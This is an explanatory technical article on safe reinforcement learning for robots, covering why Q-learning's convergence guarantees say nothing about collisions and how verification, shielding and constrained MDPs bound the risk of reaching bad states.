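# Reinforcement-learning schedulers for robots and the safety guarantees that Q-learning lacks

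## Schedulers, Q-learning and safety requirements

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns to choose actions by trying them, recording the reward or penalty that follows, and adjusting its estimate of each action's value. Roboticists use it to steer robots, route them through buildings and divide work among them. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the oldest and simplest of these methods. With enough experience, it finds the behaviour with the highest expected reward, but it does not bound the probability that this behaviour ends in a collision, or the number of collisions while the robot is still learning.

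Unlike Q-learning, probabilistic verification starts with a mathematical model of a system, including the chances that things go wrong, and computes the probability of failure from it. Researchers in this field call the rule by which a robot picks its next action a scheduler. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) combines the two approaches in a setting where neither is enough alone. A robot must cross a grid without colliding with a janitor who wanders at random. The designers know how the robot and the janitor move, but nobody knows how much fuel the robot uses on each patch of floor until it has driven over it. Verification cannot minimise fuel use that is unknown, and plain Q-learning would have to collide with the janitor to learn to avoid him.

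### The model and the rule

Both fields use the Markov decision process (MDP) as a model. An MDP has a finite set of states $S$, an initial state $s_I$, a finite set of actions and, for each state $s$ and each action $a$ available there, a probability $P(s,a)(s')$ that the next state is $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A cost function $\rho(s,a) \ge 0$ gives the amount of time, fuel or another resource that action $a$ uses in state $s$.

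Take a warehouse robot that stands at a shelf and must carry a bin to a packing station. It has two routes, with illustrative numbers:

| Action at the shelf | Cost | Probability of reaching the station | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2 minutes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Detour | 10 minutes | 1 | 0 |

The three states of this MDP are the shelf, the station and the collision. The trip ends at the station or in a collision, and the MDP counts no time after that. The corridor takes 2 minutes in either case, and a collision adds no separate penalty.

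A scheduler $\sigma$ chooses the robot's actions. A deterministic scheduler picks one action in each state, so the warehouse robot has exactly two, "always corridor" and "always detour". A randomised scheduler assigns a probability to each action, such as 1/2 to the corridor and 1/2 to the detour. Both kinds are memoryless if the choice depends only on the current state. A scheduler with memory may also use the path so far. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) distinguishes finite memory, where the robot keeps one of finitely many "modes" and updates it after each action, from infinite memory. In reinforcement learning, a scheduler is called a policy, and *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verification tool Storm, treats "policy", "strategy" and "scheduler" as synonyms.

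How general a scheduler must be depends on the objective. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that some memoryless deterministic scheduler is optimal if the aim is only to minimise the expected cost of reaching a target, or only to maximise or minimise the probability of reaching it. With a budget, such as "reach the station within 12 minutes", the scheduler needs memory because the best action in a given spot can depend on how many minutes remain. Junges and colleagues point out that when a scheduler has to both respect a safety bound and keep costs low, a randomised scheduler may beat every deterministic one.

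Once the scheduler is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone. Its transition probabilities are averages over the scheduler's choices:

$$P^{\sigma}(s,s') = \sum_{a} \sigma(s)(a)\cdot P(s,a)(s')$$

If the warehouse robot takes the corridor with probability $p$, this induced chain leads from the shelf to the collision with probability $0.05p$ and to the station with probability $1-0.05p$. An event in the MDP has a range of possible probabilities, and the scheduler determines which one it has in the induced chain.

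Optimising one quantity can leave another well short of its best value. Volk and colleagues illustrate this with a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. Storm computes a scheduler that wins with the highest possible probability, 0.631. Under this scheduler, the players pick all the cherries in time with probability 0.773. A scheduler that instead maximises the probability of picking all the cherries in time achieves 0.912.

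### Task schedulers

Most engineering departments use "scheduler" more narrowly, for the program that decides which job a machine does next. The household robot in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) has one. In a 16-hour day, it must serve three meals, give two courses of medicine, help its owner to the toilet when called and provide some entertainment. A task scheduler allots the hours, and separate motion-planning problems below it determine how the robot moves during each job.

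A task scheduler of this sort is a special case of the action rule. The state records which jobs are waiting and how much work and time each has left, and the action is the choice of the next job. *TempoNet* (2026), a learned task scheduler for computer processors, has this form. At each tick it can run one of $N$ tasks or idle, and it gains a point for each completed job and loses one for each missed deadline. *SOAR* (2026) treats a robotic warehouse in the same way. Its actions match orders with robots, and its training aims to shorten the makespan, the time until all the work is done.

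Safety requirements also carry over to task schedulers. *Safe Learning for Near Optimal Scheduling* (2020) divides tasks into hard ones, which must never miss a deadline, and soft ones, which can miss a deadline but incur a penalty. The states in which a hard task is unfinished after its deadline correspond to the collision in the warehouse. Results about schedulers in the general sense therefore apply to task schedulers too, as long as the designer can model the job system as an MDP. The word "scheduler" on its own means the action rule.

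### The Q-learning update

Q-learning keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. The number estimates the total cost of taking $a$ in $s$ and then acting as cheaply as possible ever after. Suppose the robot was in state $s$, took action $a$, paid the cost $\rho$ and arrived in $s'$. The program then changes a single entry of the table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\Bigl(\rho + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr)$$

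The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. The discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, multiplies a cost $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. The minimum over $a'$ is the table's current estimate of the lowest cost from $s'$ onward. For example, if the old entry is 6 minutes, the step took 2 minutes, the lowest entry at $s'$ is 8 minutes, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1, then the new entry is $0.5\cdot 6 + 0.5\cdot(2+8) = 8$ minutes.

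The formula does not contain the transition probabilities. The state $s'$ is drawn at random from them, and the draws average out over many visits, so the method needs no model. When learning stops, the robot follows the scheduler that takes the action with the smallest entry in each state.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the proof that the table converges. They wrote the update with rewards and a maximum; Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, used costs and a minimum, and a change of sign turns one form into the other. For a finite MDP with $\gamma < 1$, every entry $Q(s,a)$ tends to its true optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$ with probability 1, provided that the costs are bounded, that the program stores the values in a look-up table with a separate entry for each pair, and that the step sizes for each pair satisfy

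$$\sum_{i} \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_{i} \alpha_i^2 < \infty,$$

where $i$ counts the times the robot has tried that action in that state. The first sum lets the estimate travel as far as it must from a bad starting value. The second makes the random noise die out. Step sizes that shrink like $1/i$ satisfy both conditions, while a constant step size fails the second.

*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) notes that the first sum can be infinite only if the robot explores enough to try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan regard this as the theorem's most important condition, and they add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment under weaker conditions.

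Their proof uses an imaginary card game. Each step of experience is written on a card, and the cards are stacked with the latest on top. To play action $a$ in state $s$, the player works down the deck to a card that shows this state and action, then tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$, the step size written on the card. On heads, the player collects the recorded reward, moves to the recorded next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching down the deck. If the cards run out, the player receives the Q-table's initial value for that pair and the game ends. The Q-table after $n$ steps is exactly the table of optimal values for this game with $n$ cards. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and probabilities approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values approach the real optimal values too.

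A robot's trip has a natural end and its cost is the total number of minutes it takes, so the undiscounted case $\gamma = 1$ matters here. Watkins and Dayan cover this case if every scheduler eventually leads to an absorbing state, one that the process never leaves. The warehouse trip meets this condition because either route finishes it. Tsitsiklis weakened the assumption to require only that at least one scheduler reaches the end and that every scheduler that does not has infinite expected cost from some starting state. Q-learning then converges if the costs and the initial table entries are all nonnegative. He also allowed the choice of what to try next to depend on past experience, which is necessary for any robot that learns on the move.

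The theorem concerns expected total cost, discounted or not. The set of bad states does not appear in the update, the conditions or the conclusion. Two actions with equal expected cost receive equal values in the limit even if one of them sometimes wrecks the robot, unless the wreck is counted in $\rho$. The theorem also applies only in the limit, so it bounds neither the quality of the table after a million steps nor what happens during those steps. The version in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same conditions and conclusion. Even this guarantee does not cover many current systems. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may fail to converge when something other than a look-up table represents the values, and deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network.

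### The safety specification

A requirement about danger therefore has to come from outside the learning problem. The standard form names a set $T$ of bad states and a bound $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\le \lambda}(\lozenge T)$$

The diamond means "eventually", so the expression requires the probability of ever reaching $T$ from the initial state to be at most $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0$, the robot must never reach $T$. In the warehouse, $T$ contains only the collision state. Junges and colleagues pair this safety specification with a performance specification, which caps the expected cost of reaching a set of goal states.

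The bound applies to one run of the model, and the designer decides what counts as a run. If a run is a single trip and $\lambda$ is 0.001, a robot that just meets the bound and makes a thousand independent trips has a probability of about 0.63 of at least one collision. A designer who wants to limit the risk over a year has to model the whole year as one run, or choose a much smaller $\lambda$ for each trip.

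In verification, an MDP satisfies the specification when every scheduler meets the bound. Synthesis requires only one scheduler that does. Both conditions can be checked by computing the greatest and least probabilities of reaching $T$ over all schedulers. If the greatest is at most $\lambda$, every scheduler is safe and any learning method will do. If the least exceeds $\lambda$, no scheduler is safe, and the designer has to change the machine or the building. Most robots worth studying lie in between, where safety depends on which scheduler the robot follows.

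### Computing the probability of reaching a bad state

Model checking computes these two numbers by working backwards from $T$. Let $x_s$ stand for the probability of reaching $T$ from state $s$. Set $x_s = 1$ for the states in $T$ and $x_s = 0$ for all others. Then recompute every state outside $T$, over and over, from the values of its successors:

$$x_s \leftarrow \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\, x_{s'}$$

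After $k$ rounds, $x_s$ is the greatest probability of reaching $T$ within $k$ steps, and as $k$ grows it increases towards the greatest probability of eventually reaching $T$. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the least probability. For the warehouse robot, one round is enough to find that the greatest and least probabilities at the shelf are 0.05 and 0. The actions that attain the maximum or minimum also help identify a scheduler that achieves it. In a small version of the board game, Volk and colleagues show a position where picking an apple leads to a winning probability of 19/24 and picking a cherry leads to 20/27. The maximum is 19/24, so the optimal scheduler picks the apple.

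Most models need more rounds. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a robot on a small grid. When it tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays where it is. If the cell to the east were the only bad state and the robot kept trying to move east, the values after each round would be 0.6, 0.84, 0.936, 0.974 and so on, approaching 1.

This procedure, value iteration, never quite reaches the exact answer, so a program has to decide when to stop. Tools have commonly stopped once two successive rounds differ by less than some tolerance. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, stress that this rule is unsound and that the result can be arbitrarily wrong. For example, if the move into the bad cell succeeds with probability 0.001 per attempt, the first round changes the value from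 0 to 0.001. A tolerance of 0.01 ends the calculation there, although the true value is 1. When Volk and colleagues loosen Storm's precision setting from its default of one in a million to 0.1, the board game's winning probability comes out as 0.582 instead of 0.631. Such an error is harmless in a game but dangerous in a safety specification, because values that climb from zero make the robot look safer than it is.

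Interval iteration fixes the stopping rule by running the same calculation twice, once from a lower bound that starts at 0 and once from an upper bound that starts at 1, and stopping when the two are close. The true value always lies between the two bounds. If the robot can move among a few states for ever, their upper bounds can stay at 1 because each depends on the others, so the algorithm must first remove such loops from the model. Kohlen and colleagues proved all of this correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their proof also covers the executable code and its rounding of numbers. This was worth doing because the published pseudocode of another sound method had an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models, and an existing tool's version of interval iteration for expected rewards failed to converge on some inputs.

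A correctly calculated result holds for the model, which may not match the real warehouse. Volk and colleagues let each face of the board game's die have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6. The best achievable winning probability then ranges from 0.43 to 0.80, and they observe that this small uncertainty about the die matters far more than how the players play.

### Rules about sequences of events

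Many requirements depend on what happened earlier, not just on the current state. For example, "After a low-battery warning, start no new job until you have charged" forbids an action that is fine at other times. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds the time operators "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. To check the rule, a program translates it into an automaton, a small machine that switches between modes as events occur. This automaton needs three modes. It starts in "normal", moves to "warned" when the warning comes, and returns to "normal" when the robot charges. If the robot starts a job while the mode is "warned", the automaton moves to "broken" and stays there. The program then builds a product MDP, in which each state pairs a state of the original MDP with a mode. The product has at most three times as many states as the original, and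 the rule becomes an ordinary safety specification in which $T$ is the set of all pairs whose mode is "broken". A memoryless scheduler for the product is a finite-memory scheduler for the robot, and the only thing it has to remember about the past is the mode.

Some rules, such as "visit the charger again and again for ever", have no definite moment of violation. For these, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a richer type of automaton and a search for groups of states in which the robot can remain for ever. The backward calculation then proceeds as before. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the MDP but, in the worst case, doubly exponentially with the length of the formula expressing the rule.

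## How Q-learning produces unsafe behaviour

A robot that learns by Q-learning can end up in a bad state for six reasons, which need different fixes. If the values are stored in a look-up table, unlimited experience corrects estimates based on too few accidents. It does not fix an objective that leaves out danger, a discount factor that gives later harm too little weight, or a state description that omits signs of danger. Exploration is different because the robot does the damage while gaining experience.

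### The objective omits safety

A collision in the warehouse adds nothing to the cost, so a trip that ends in one produces the same update as a trip that ends at the station. The table entries for the corridor and the detour converge to 2 and 10 minutes, so the learner settles on the corridor, and 5% of its trips end in a collision however long it trains. The algorithm has worked correctly, because this scheduler has the minimal expected cost, as expected under the convergence theorem.

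An objective that minimises travel time can even favour crashing. If collisions happen halfway down the corridor, those trips last 1 minute instead of 2, and the expected trip time drops to $0.95\cdot 2 + 0.05\cdot 1 = 1.95$ minutes. An objective that maximises rewards discourages crashes that end the run, because the robot loses the rewards it would have gone on to collect. This deterrent disappears if the run continues. *CAPSULE* (2026), a comparison of safe-learning methods on simulated robots, includes a running robot whose episode continues after it topples or exceeds its speed limit, and there the learners could collect high rewards while committing many violations. On a simulated hopping robot, TRPO-Lag had the most violations and also earned more reward because it did not keep to the safety constraints. TRPO-Lag already applies an adjustable penalty for violations, so including a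 penalty does not guarantee that a method will keep to the constraints.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that safety is not just another reward term, because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, may be unacceptable even during training, and may not fit a smooth penalty. Simple arithmetic supports the first two reasons.

### Exploration takes unsafe actions

Suppose the designer now adds a penalty of 1,000 minutes for every collision, which is easily enough to make the detour the better route, and the learner has settled on the detour. Q-learning still has to try other actions from time to time. The usual rule, epsilon-greedy, takes the action with the best estimate most of the time and a random action a fixed share of the time. If the robot picks one of the two routes at random on 10% of trips, it drives the corridor on 5% of trips, and 5% of those end in a collision. That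 is an expected 0.0025 collisions per trip, so the robot fails a specification of $\lambda = 0.001$ while it is still learning, even though the scheduler that the table describes meets the strictest specification, $\lambda = 0$.

Most robots choose many actions per trip, so the risk accumulates. If a robot drives 100 steps along a ledge, makes a random move on 10% of steps, and goes over the edge on one random move in four, its risk of falling is only 2.5% at each step but about 92% over the whole ledge.

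Reducing exploration over time lowers the accident rate but does not limit the total number of accidents. Convergence requires infinitely many corridor trips, and with a 5% risk of collision on each trip, that means infinitely many collisions. The total may grow very slowly. If the robot chooses at random on trip $n$ with probability $1/n$, it can expect about 3.7 exploratory corridor trips in its first thousand trips and 7.2 in its first million. Collisions are then rare, but after a million trips the robot has had only about seven exploratory trips with which to correct its estimate for the corridor.

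Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the usual exploration guarantees also assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake can eventually be undone. Most physical systems would break before they had explored much, and a helicopter that has crashed cannot fly back to its starting point. Moldovan and Abbeel call exploration safe if the robot, when recalled, could still return home with at least a chosen probability. They prove that deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means no efficient method for all cases is known, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can compute.

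Their algorithm relies on beliefs that link one state to another, so the robot can learn about an action before trying it. A Q-table has no such links, so its entry for a corridor changes only when the robot drives that corridor. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), who approach the problem from verification, likewise observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that a learner can avoid every undesirable state during exploration only if somebody supplies outside knowledge.

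*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) reports how many safety violations a real robot committed while learning. The robot, a two-armed Tiago on wheels, trained for 50 minutes on each of four tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard while avoiding an obstacle and sweeping rubbish into a bag. With SERL, which learns from scratch using neural-network estimates of action values, it committed 45 violations across the four tasks and then failed all 40 test trials. With RLPD, which also uses data from a simulator, it succeeded in 9 of 40 trials but committed 130 violations. The paper's own method restricts the robot to movements that it has practised in a rough simulator, under a reward that discourages dangerous ones. With this method, the robot committed 5 violations and succeeded in 33 of 40 trials. The outside knowledge helped a great deal but did not eliminate violations, and the counts come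 from only one robot.

### Rare harm takes long to show

The penalty of 1,000 minutes enters the table only when a collision happens. Until then, the corridor's estimate stays at 2 minutes, so the corridor looks like the better route. More than a third of such learners would complete 20 corridor trips without a collision ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$) and so have no sign of danger. Even 20 clean trips are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a collision probability of up to 14%.

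The robot must drive the corridor 59 times to have a 95% chance of at least one collision. If the collision probability were 0.001 instead of 0.05, it would need 2,995 trips. In both cases the expected number of collisions over those trips is about three. A learner that can discover a danger only by experiencing it therefore has roughly the same number of accidents whether the danger is common or rare, but it takes much longer to discover a rare one.

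The learner may return to the corridor even after a collision there. With a constant step size of $\alpha = 0.1$, the first collision raises the corridor's entry from 2 to 102 minutes, and the learner switches to the detour. Each later exploratory trip without a collision removes a tenth of the excess over 2. After 24 such trips in a row, which have a probability of 0.29, the entry is 9.98, just under the detour's 10, and the learner goes back to the corridor. Step sizes that shrink like $1/i$ turn the entry into a plain average, which converges to the true value of 52 minutes. With enough data, such step sizes remove this cause of unsafe behaviour, but only after the collisions that supplied the data.

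### Discounting shrinks distant harm

Many robots' tasks have no natural end, so their designers choose a discount factor below 1 to keep the total cost finite. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 100 steps ahead counts for $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of its penalty. At 500 steps the factor is 0.0066, and the penalty of 1,000 minutes shrinks to 6.6. A learner will therefore take an action that saves 8 minutes now even if it is certain to cause a collision 500 steps later. More training reinforces this choice, because the table converges to the optimal discounted values, and the action has the lower discounted cost.

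The length of time that 100 steps cover depends on how often the robot makes a decision. For a warehouse robot that picks a route every few minutes, 100 steps take hours, while for a walking robot that chooses a movement 40 times a second, they take 2.5 seconds.

Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 increases the factor at 500 steps to 0.61 but slows learning, because estimates then depend on events much further in the future. The safety specification $\mathbb{P}_{\le\lambda}(\lozenge T)$ has no discount, so a collision in the last minute of the run counts against it as much as one in the first. A learner with $\gamma < 1$ therefore optimises a different quantity from the one the specification limits, even if the penalty is otherwise well chosen.

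### Value estimates err

While the table's entries are still noisy, the minimum in the Q-learning update introduces a bias. Suppose two actions are available at the next state, both with a true cost of 10 minutes, and each estimate is 8 or 12 with equal probability, independently of the other. The lower of the two is 8 in three cases out of four, so its average is 9. With five such actions the average drops to 8.125. In general,

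$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_a \hat Q(s,a)\Bigr] \;\le\; \min_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat Q(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $\hat Q$ is the noisy estimate. Each estimate can be right on average while the minimum is too low. The literature calls this overestimation bias because it usually works with rewards and a maximum, where the same effect makes values too high. The update then copies the error into the entries of earlier states, so it spreads backwards through the table.

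The bias matters for safety because the learner underestimates the cost of a dangerous action that has not yet caused an accident. If a warehouse has ten corridors instead of one, each with a collision probability of 5%, and the learner has tried each of them 20 times, the probability that at least one corridor has had no collisions is about 99%. That corridor's entry will be the lowest, so the learner will choose it and rate it at 2 minutes. The more actions there are to choose from, the more likely the learner is to choose a dangerous one that has not yet caused an accident.

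Double Q-learning, a common remedy for this overestimation, keeps two tables and uses one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. In the example with 8 and 12, the second table's estimate averages 10, which is the correct value. Even with a single table, the bias fades as the noise dies out if the conditions of the convergence theorem hold.

With a neural network the theorem no longer applies. An update to a network changes weights that many states share, and so it also moves the values from which the program computes its next targets. A very small example shows what can go wrong. Let a single weight $w$ represent two states, with estimated cost $w$ in the first and $2w$ in the second. Moving from the first to the second costs nothing, and neither does anything afterwards, so the correct weight is 0. If the program trains on this one transition, each update is

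$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(\gamma\cdot 2w - w).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this multiplies $w$ by 1.098 every time. Starting from 1, the weight passes 100 within 50 updates, and further updates on the same transition keep increasing it. Training on the second state as well would bring it back down, so the outcome depends on which experiences the program trains on. Large networks often do learn useful values in practice, but no theorem like those for tabular Q-learning guarantees that a particular network has done so, and more data may not help.

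### The state or the simulator leaves something out

Suppose that forklifts use the warehouse corridor during a quarter of the working hours, and that the collision probability is 0.2 in those hours and 0 in the rest. The average is still 0.05. If the state does not include the hour, Q-learning can learn only this average, however many trips the robot makes. With a collision penalty of 100 minutes, the corridor's entry in the Q-table converges to $2 + 0.05\cdot 100 = 7$, so the robot drives the corridor at all hours and collides on a fifth of its trips among the forklifts. If the state included the hour, the corridor's entries would be 22 with forklifts and 2 without, and the robot would take the detour when forklifts are present and never collide.

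Training in simulation raises a similar problem, because unlimited simulated trips converge to the best scheduler for the simulator. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derive a bound on how much this can matter. Let $C_{\text{sim}}$ and $C_{\text{real}}$ be the expected discounted safety costs of one policy in the simulator and on the robot. Then

$$C_{\text{real}} \le C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

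where $D$ is the average distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, and $L$ measures how sharply the future safety cost changes from one state to a neighbouring one. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99. The formula gives an upper limit and the real gap may be much smaller, but it explains how a simulator that is nearly right at every step can still be badly wrong about safety.

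They then tested the gap between simulation and reality on a four-legged Unitree Go1 and a remote-controlled race car. The standard precaution, domain randomisation, varies masses, motor strengths and similar quantities during training so that the policy can cope with the variation. On both machines, policies trained this way kept within their safety limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality. For the Go1, the limit concerned how often a joint entered the outer quarter of its range. Wider randomisation does not help much when the varied parameters don't include the missing effect. In a simulated version of the car task, the training model ignored how the tyres interact with the ground, and the policy remained unsafe in a more realistic model even after the range of throttle settings was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

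The most detailed recent measurement comes from *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, in which Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran a walking policy on a Unitree H1 humanoid for about a minute and counted how often any joint broke a limit. They had trained the policy with a safe-learning method that ends training episodes at random when the robot violates a constraint. The policy committed 3.14 violations per second in simulation and 10.04 on the real robot. Violations of torque limits, which the training covered, rose from 3.14 to 8.97 per second. Another 1.05 per second were violations of joint-speed limits, which the training did not cover. The manufacturer's model of the H1 was off by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's mass, and the team had only partly corrected it. Most of these violations are overloaded motors rather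 than falls, so the count measures broken limits more than danger to bystanders.

The same team tried a publicly available policy, trained without safety constraints, on a Kinova robot arm. When they started the arm from the manufacturer's default posture instead of the training posture, it ran past a joint limit and triggered a safety shutdown.

Although neither policy was trained with Q-learning, the mismatch between the model and the real robot does not depend on the learning rule. Training on the real robot would remove the mismatch, but exploration would again cause accidents.

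### The MiniGrid Safe experiment

On a real robot, several of these causes act together, and it is hard to compare learners with and without protection under equal conditions. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) made this comparison in simulation in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They added slippery tiles and moving opponents to MiniGrid, a popular library of grid worlds, and called the result MiniGrid Safe. They then trained agents in two environments. Some agents had a shield, which blocks actions whose computed risk exceeds a threshold, and the others learned without one. Each result is an average over five runs.

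In the first environment, the agent has to reach a goal across slippery tiles beside lava, where it slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on how the tile tilts. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with shields at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and without a shield. Both shields kept the agent some distance from the lava. The shielded agents reached high reward early, with a few violations, which a threshold above zero allows. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

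The problem would have been hard to see in the agent's reward curve. An agent that ends in the lava in a fraction $p$ of episodes and otherwise reaches the goal earns $1 - 2p$ on average. At $p = 0.05$ that is 0.9 out of a possible 1, which makes the task look almost solved. The objective included a penalty for lava, so a missing penalty cannot explain the failures. The cause could be a penalty too small for the risk, continued exploration, or both, and the experiment does not show which.

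The second environment replaces the lava with an opponent that patrols the grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with penalties of 1 for being caught and 0.01 for every step, so being caught carries the same penalty as 100 extra steps. The shield's threshold was 0, and it was calculated for an opponent that always makes the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and persistently avoided the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, so its reward stayed low and the number of catches rose steadily until the end of training. The shield did not reduce performance here, because the agent no longer had to learn by trial and error how to avoid the opponent.

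The experiment provides only limited evidence about Q-learning on robots, for two reasons. First, the agents learned with PPO. Like Q-learning, PPO optimises expected reward and explores by taking random actions, but it adjusts the policy directly instead of choosing the lowest entry in a table. Second, the shields operated under ideal conditions, because the software generated their safety model from the environment itself, so the model was guaranteed to match.

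## Penalties and constraints on expected cost

When an objective doesn't account for danger, designers usually add a penalty, which is an extra cost $c$ for reaching a bad state, and train the robot as before. The unshielded agents in MiniGrid Safe kept slipping into the lava despite such a penalty. How much a penalty can achieve depends mainly on whether the designer wants no risk or will accept a small, limited amount.

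### A fixed penalty picks one route

If each collision in the warehouse carries a penalty of $c$ minutes, a corridor trip counts as $2 + 0.05c$ minutes on average and the detour as 10. The optimal scheduler therefore always chooses the corridor when $c$ is below 160 and always chooses the detour when $c$ is above 160. This threshold depends on quantities the designer may not know. If the collision probability were 0.001 instead of 0.05, the threshold would be 8,000. If the collision came 100 steps after the choice of route and $\gamma$ were 0.99, discounting would reduce the penalty to 37% of its value, and the threshold would rise from 160 to about 437.

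Now suppose the warehouse tolerates a collision on at most 2% of trips, so $\lambda = 0.02$. A scheduler that takes the corridor with probability $p$ meets this bound if $0.05p \le 0.02$, so $p$ can be as high as 0.4. The expected travel time is then $0.4\cdot 2 + 0.6\cdot 10 = 6.8$ minutes, which is 3.2 minutes shorter than always taking the detour.

No fixed penalty leads a greedy learner to this scheduler. With $c$ below 160, the robot always takes the corridor and collides on 5% of trips. With $c$ above 160, it never takes the corridor and loses the 3.2-minute saving. At exactly 160, every mixture of the two routes has the same total cost of 10 minutes, so the two Q-table entries tie and give no basis for taking the corridor 40% of the time rather than always or never.

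### Constrained MDPs and the multiplier

A constrained MDP keeps the limit separate from the cost:

$$\min_{\sigma}\ \mathbb{E}^{\sigma}\Bigl[\sum_t \rho(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}^{\sigma}\Bigl[\sum_t d_i(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \le b_i \ \text{ for each } i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a further cost, such as energy or noise, and $b_i$ is its limit. The safety specification is a special case. Let $d$ be 1 on the step that enters $T$ and 0 on every other step, and let the run end once it enters $T$. The expected total of $d$ is then the probability of reaching $T$, and its limit is $\lambda$.

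Most learning methods for constrained MDPs work with the Lagrangian, which brings the constraint back into the objective with a multiplier $c$:

$$L(\sigma, c) = \mathbb{E}^{\sigma}[\text{cost}] + c\,\bigl(\mathbb{P}^{\sigma}(\lozenge T) - \lambda\bigr).$$

For a fixed $c$, the term $c\lambda$ is a constant, so minimising $L$ is the same problem as before with a penalty of $c$, and Q-learning can solve it. In the warehouse, the minimum is $2 + 0.03c$ for $c$ up to 160 and $10 - 0.02c$ from there on. Its highest value, at $c = 160$, is 6.8, which is also the cost of the best scheduler that respects the limit. This equality, called strong duality, holds for constrained MDPs in general. Minimising $L$ with the right multiplier therefore gives the best achievable cost, but not necessarily the scheduler that achieves it.

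Since nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, the program adjusts it. After each period of, say, a hundred trips, it compares the fraction of collisions $\hat p$ with the limit:

$$c \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; c + \eta\,(\hat p - \lambda)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. On average, a period in the corridor raises $c$ by $0.03\eta$ and a period on the detour lowers it by $0.02\eta$. With $\eta = 1{,}000$ and a starting value of 155, and ignoring random variation, the multiplier goes 155, 185, 165, 145, 175 and back to 155. The robot takes the corridor at 155 and 145 and the detour at the other three values. Over the cycle it therefore uses the corridor in two periods out of five, collides on 2% of trips and averages 6.8 minutes.

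This balance does not depend on the particular numbers. The multiplier grows by $\eta$ times the accumulated excess of collisions over the limit, so if the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess must shrink to zero. But a designer who stops training after any one period gets either the corridor, which breaks the limit, or the detour, which wastes time. The designer could get the 40% mixture by storing the scheduler from every period and drawing one at random before each trip. This is easy with two routes but impractical with thousands of neural networks, whose weights cannot simply be averaged instead.

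### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same difficulty in a task that doesn't involve accidents. A robot moves among three regions, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in $R_1$, at least a third in $R_2$, and as much of the rest as possible in $R_0$. A scheduler that chooses between the two available actions with equal probability solves the task, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each region.

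To turn this into a single reward, the designer assigns 1 to each step in $R_0$, $c_1$ to each step in $R_1$ and $c_2$ to each step in $R_2$. If both weights are below 1, the best scheduler returns to $R_0$ as often as it can, which is half the time. The remaining half is too little for $R_1$ and $R_2$ to get a third each. If either weight is above 1, the best scheduler stays forever in a region with the largest weight. The wanted scheduler is optimal only at $c_1 = c_2 = 1$, where every scheduler is optimal because every step has a reward of 1.

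Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every solution of the constrained problem is also optimal for the weighted reward at the best multipliers. The weighting $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ does not exclude the wanted scheduler. But some schedulers that ignore the requirements earn the same weighted reward, so maximizing it does not guarantee the wanted scheduler. The statement in their paper's abstract that no linear combination of rewards can induce the desired policy refers to this missing guarantee.

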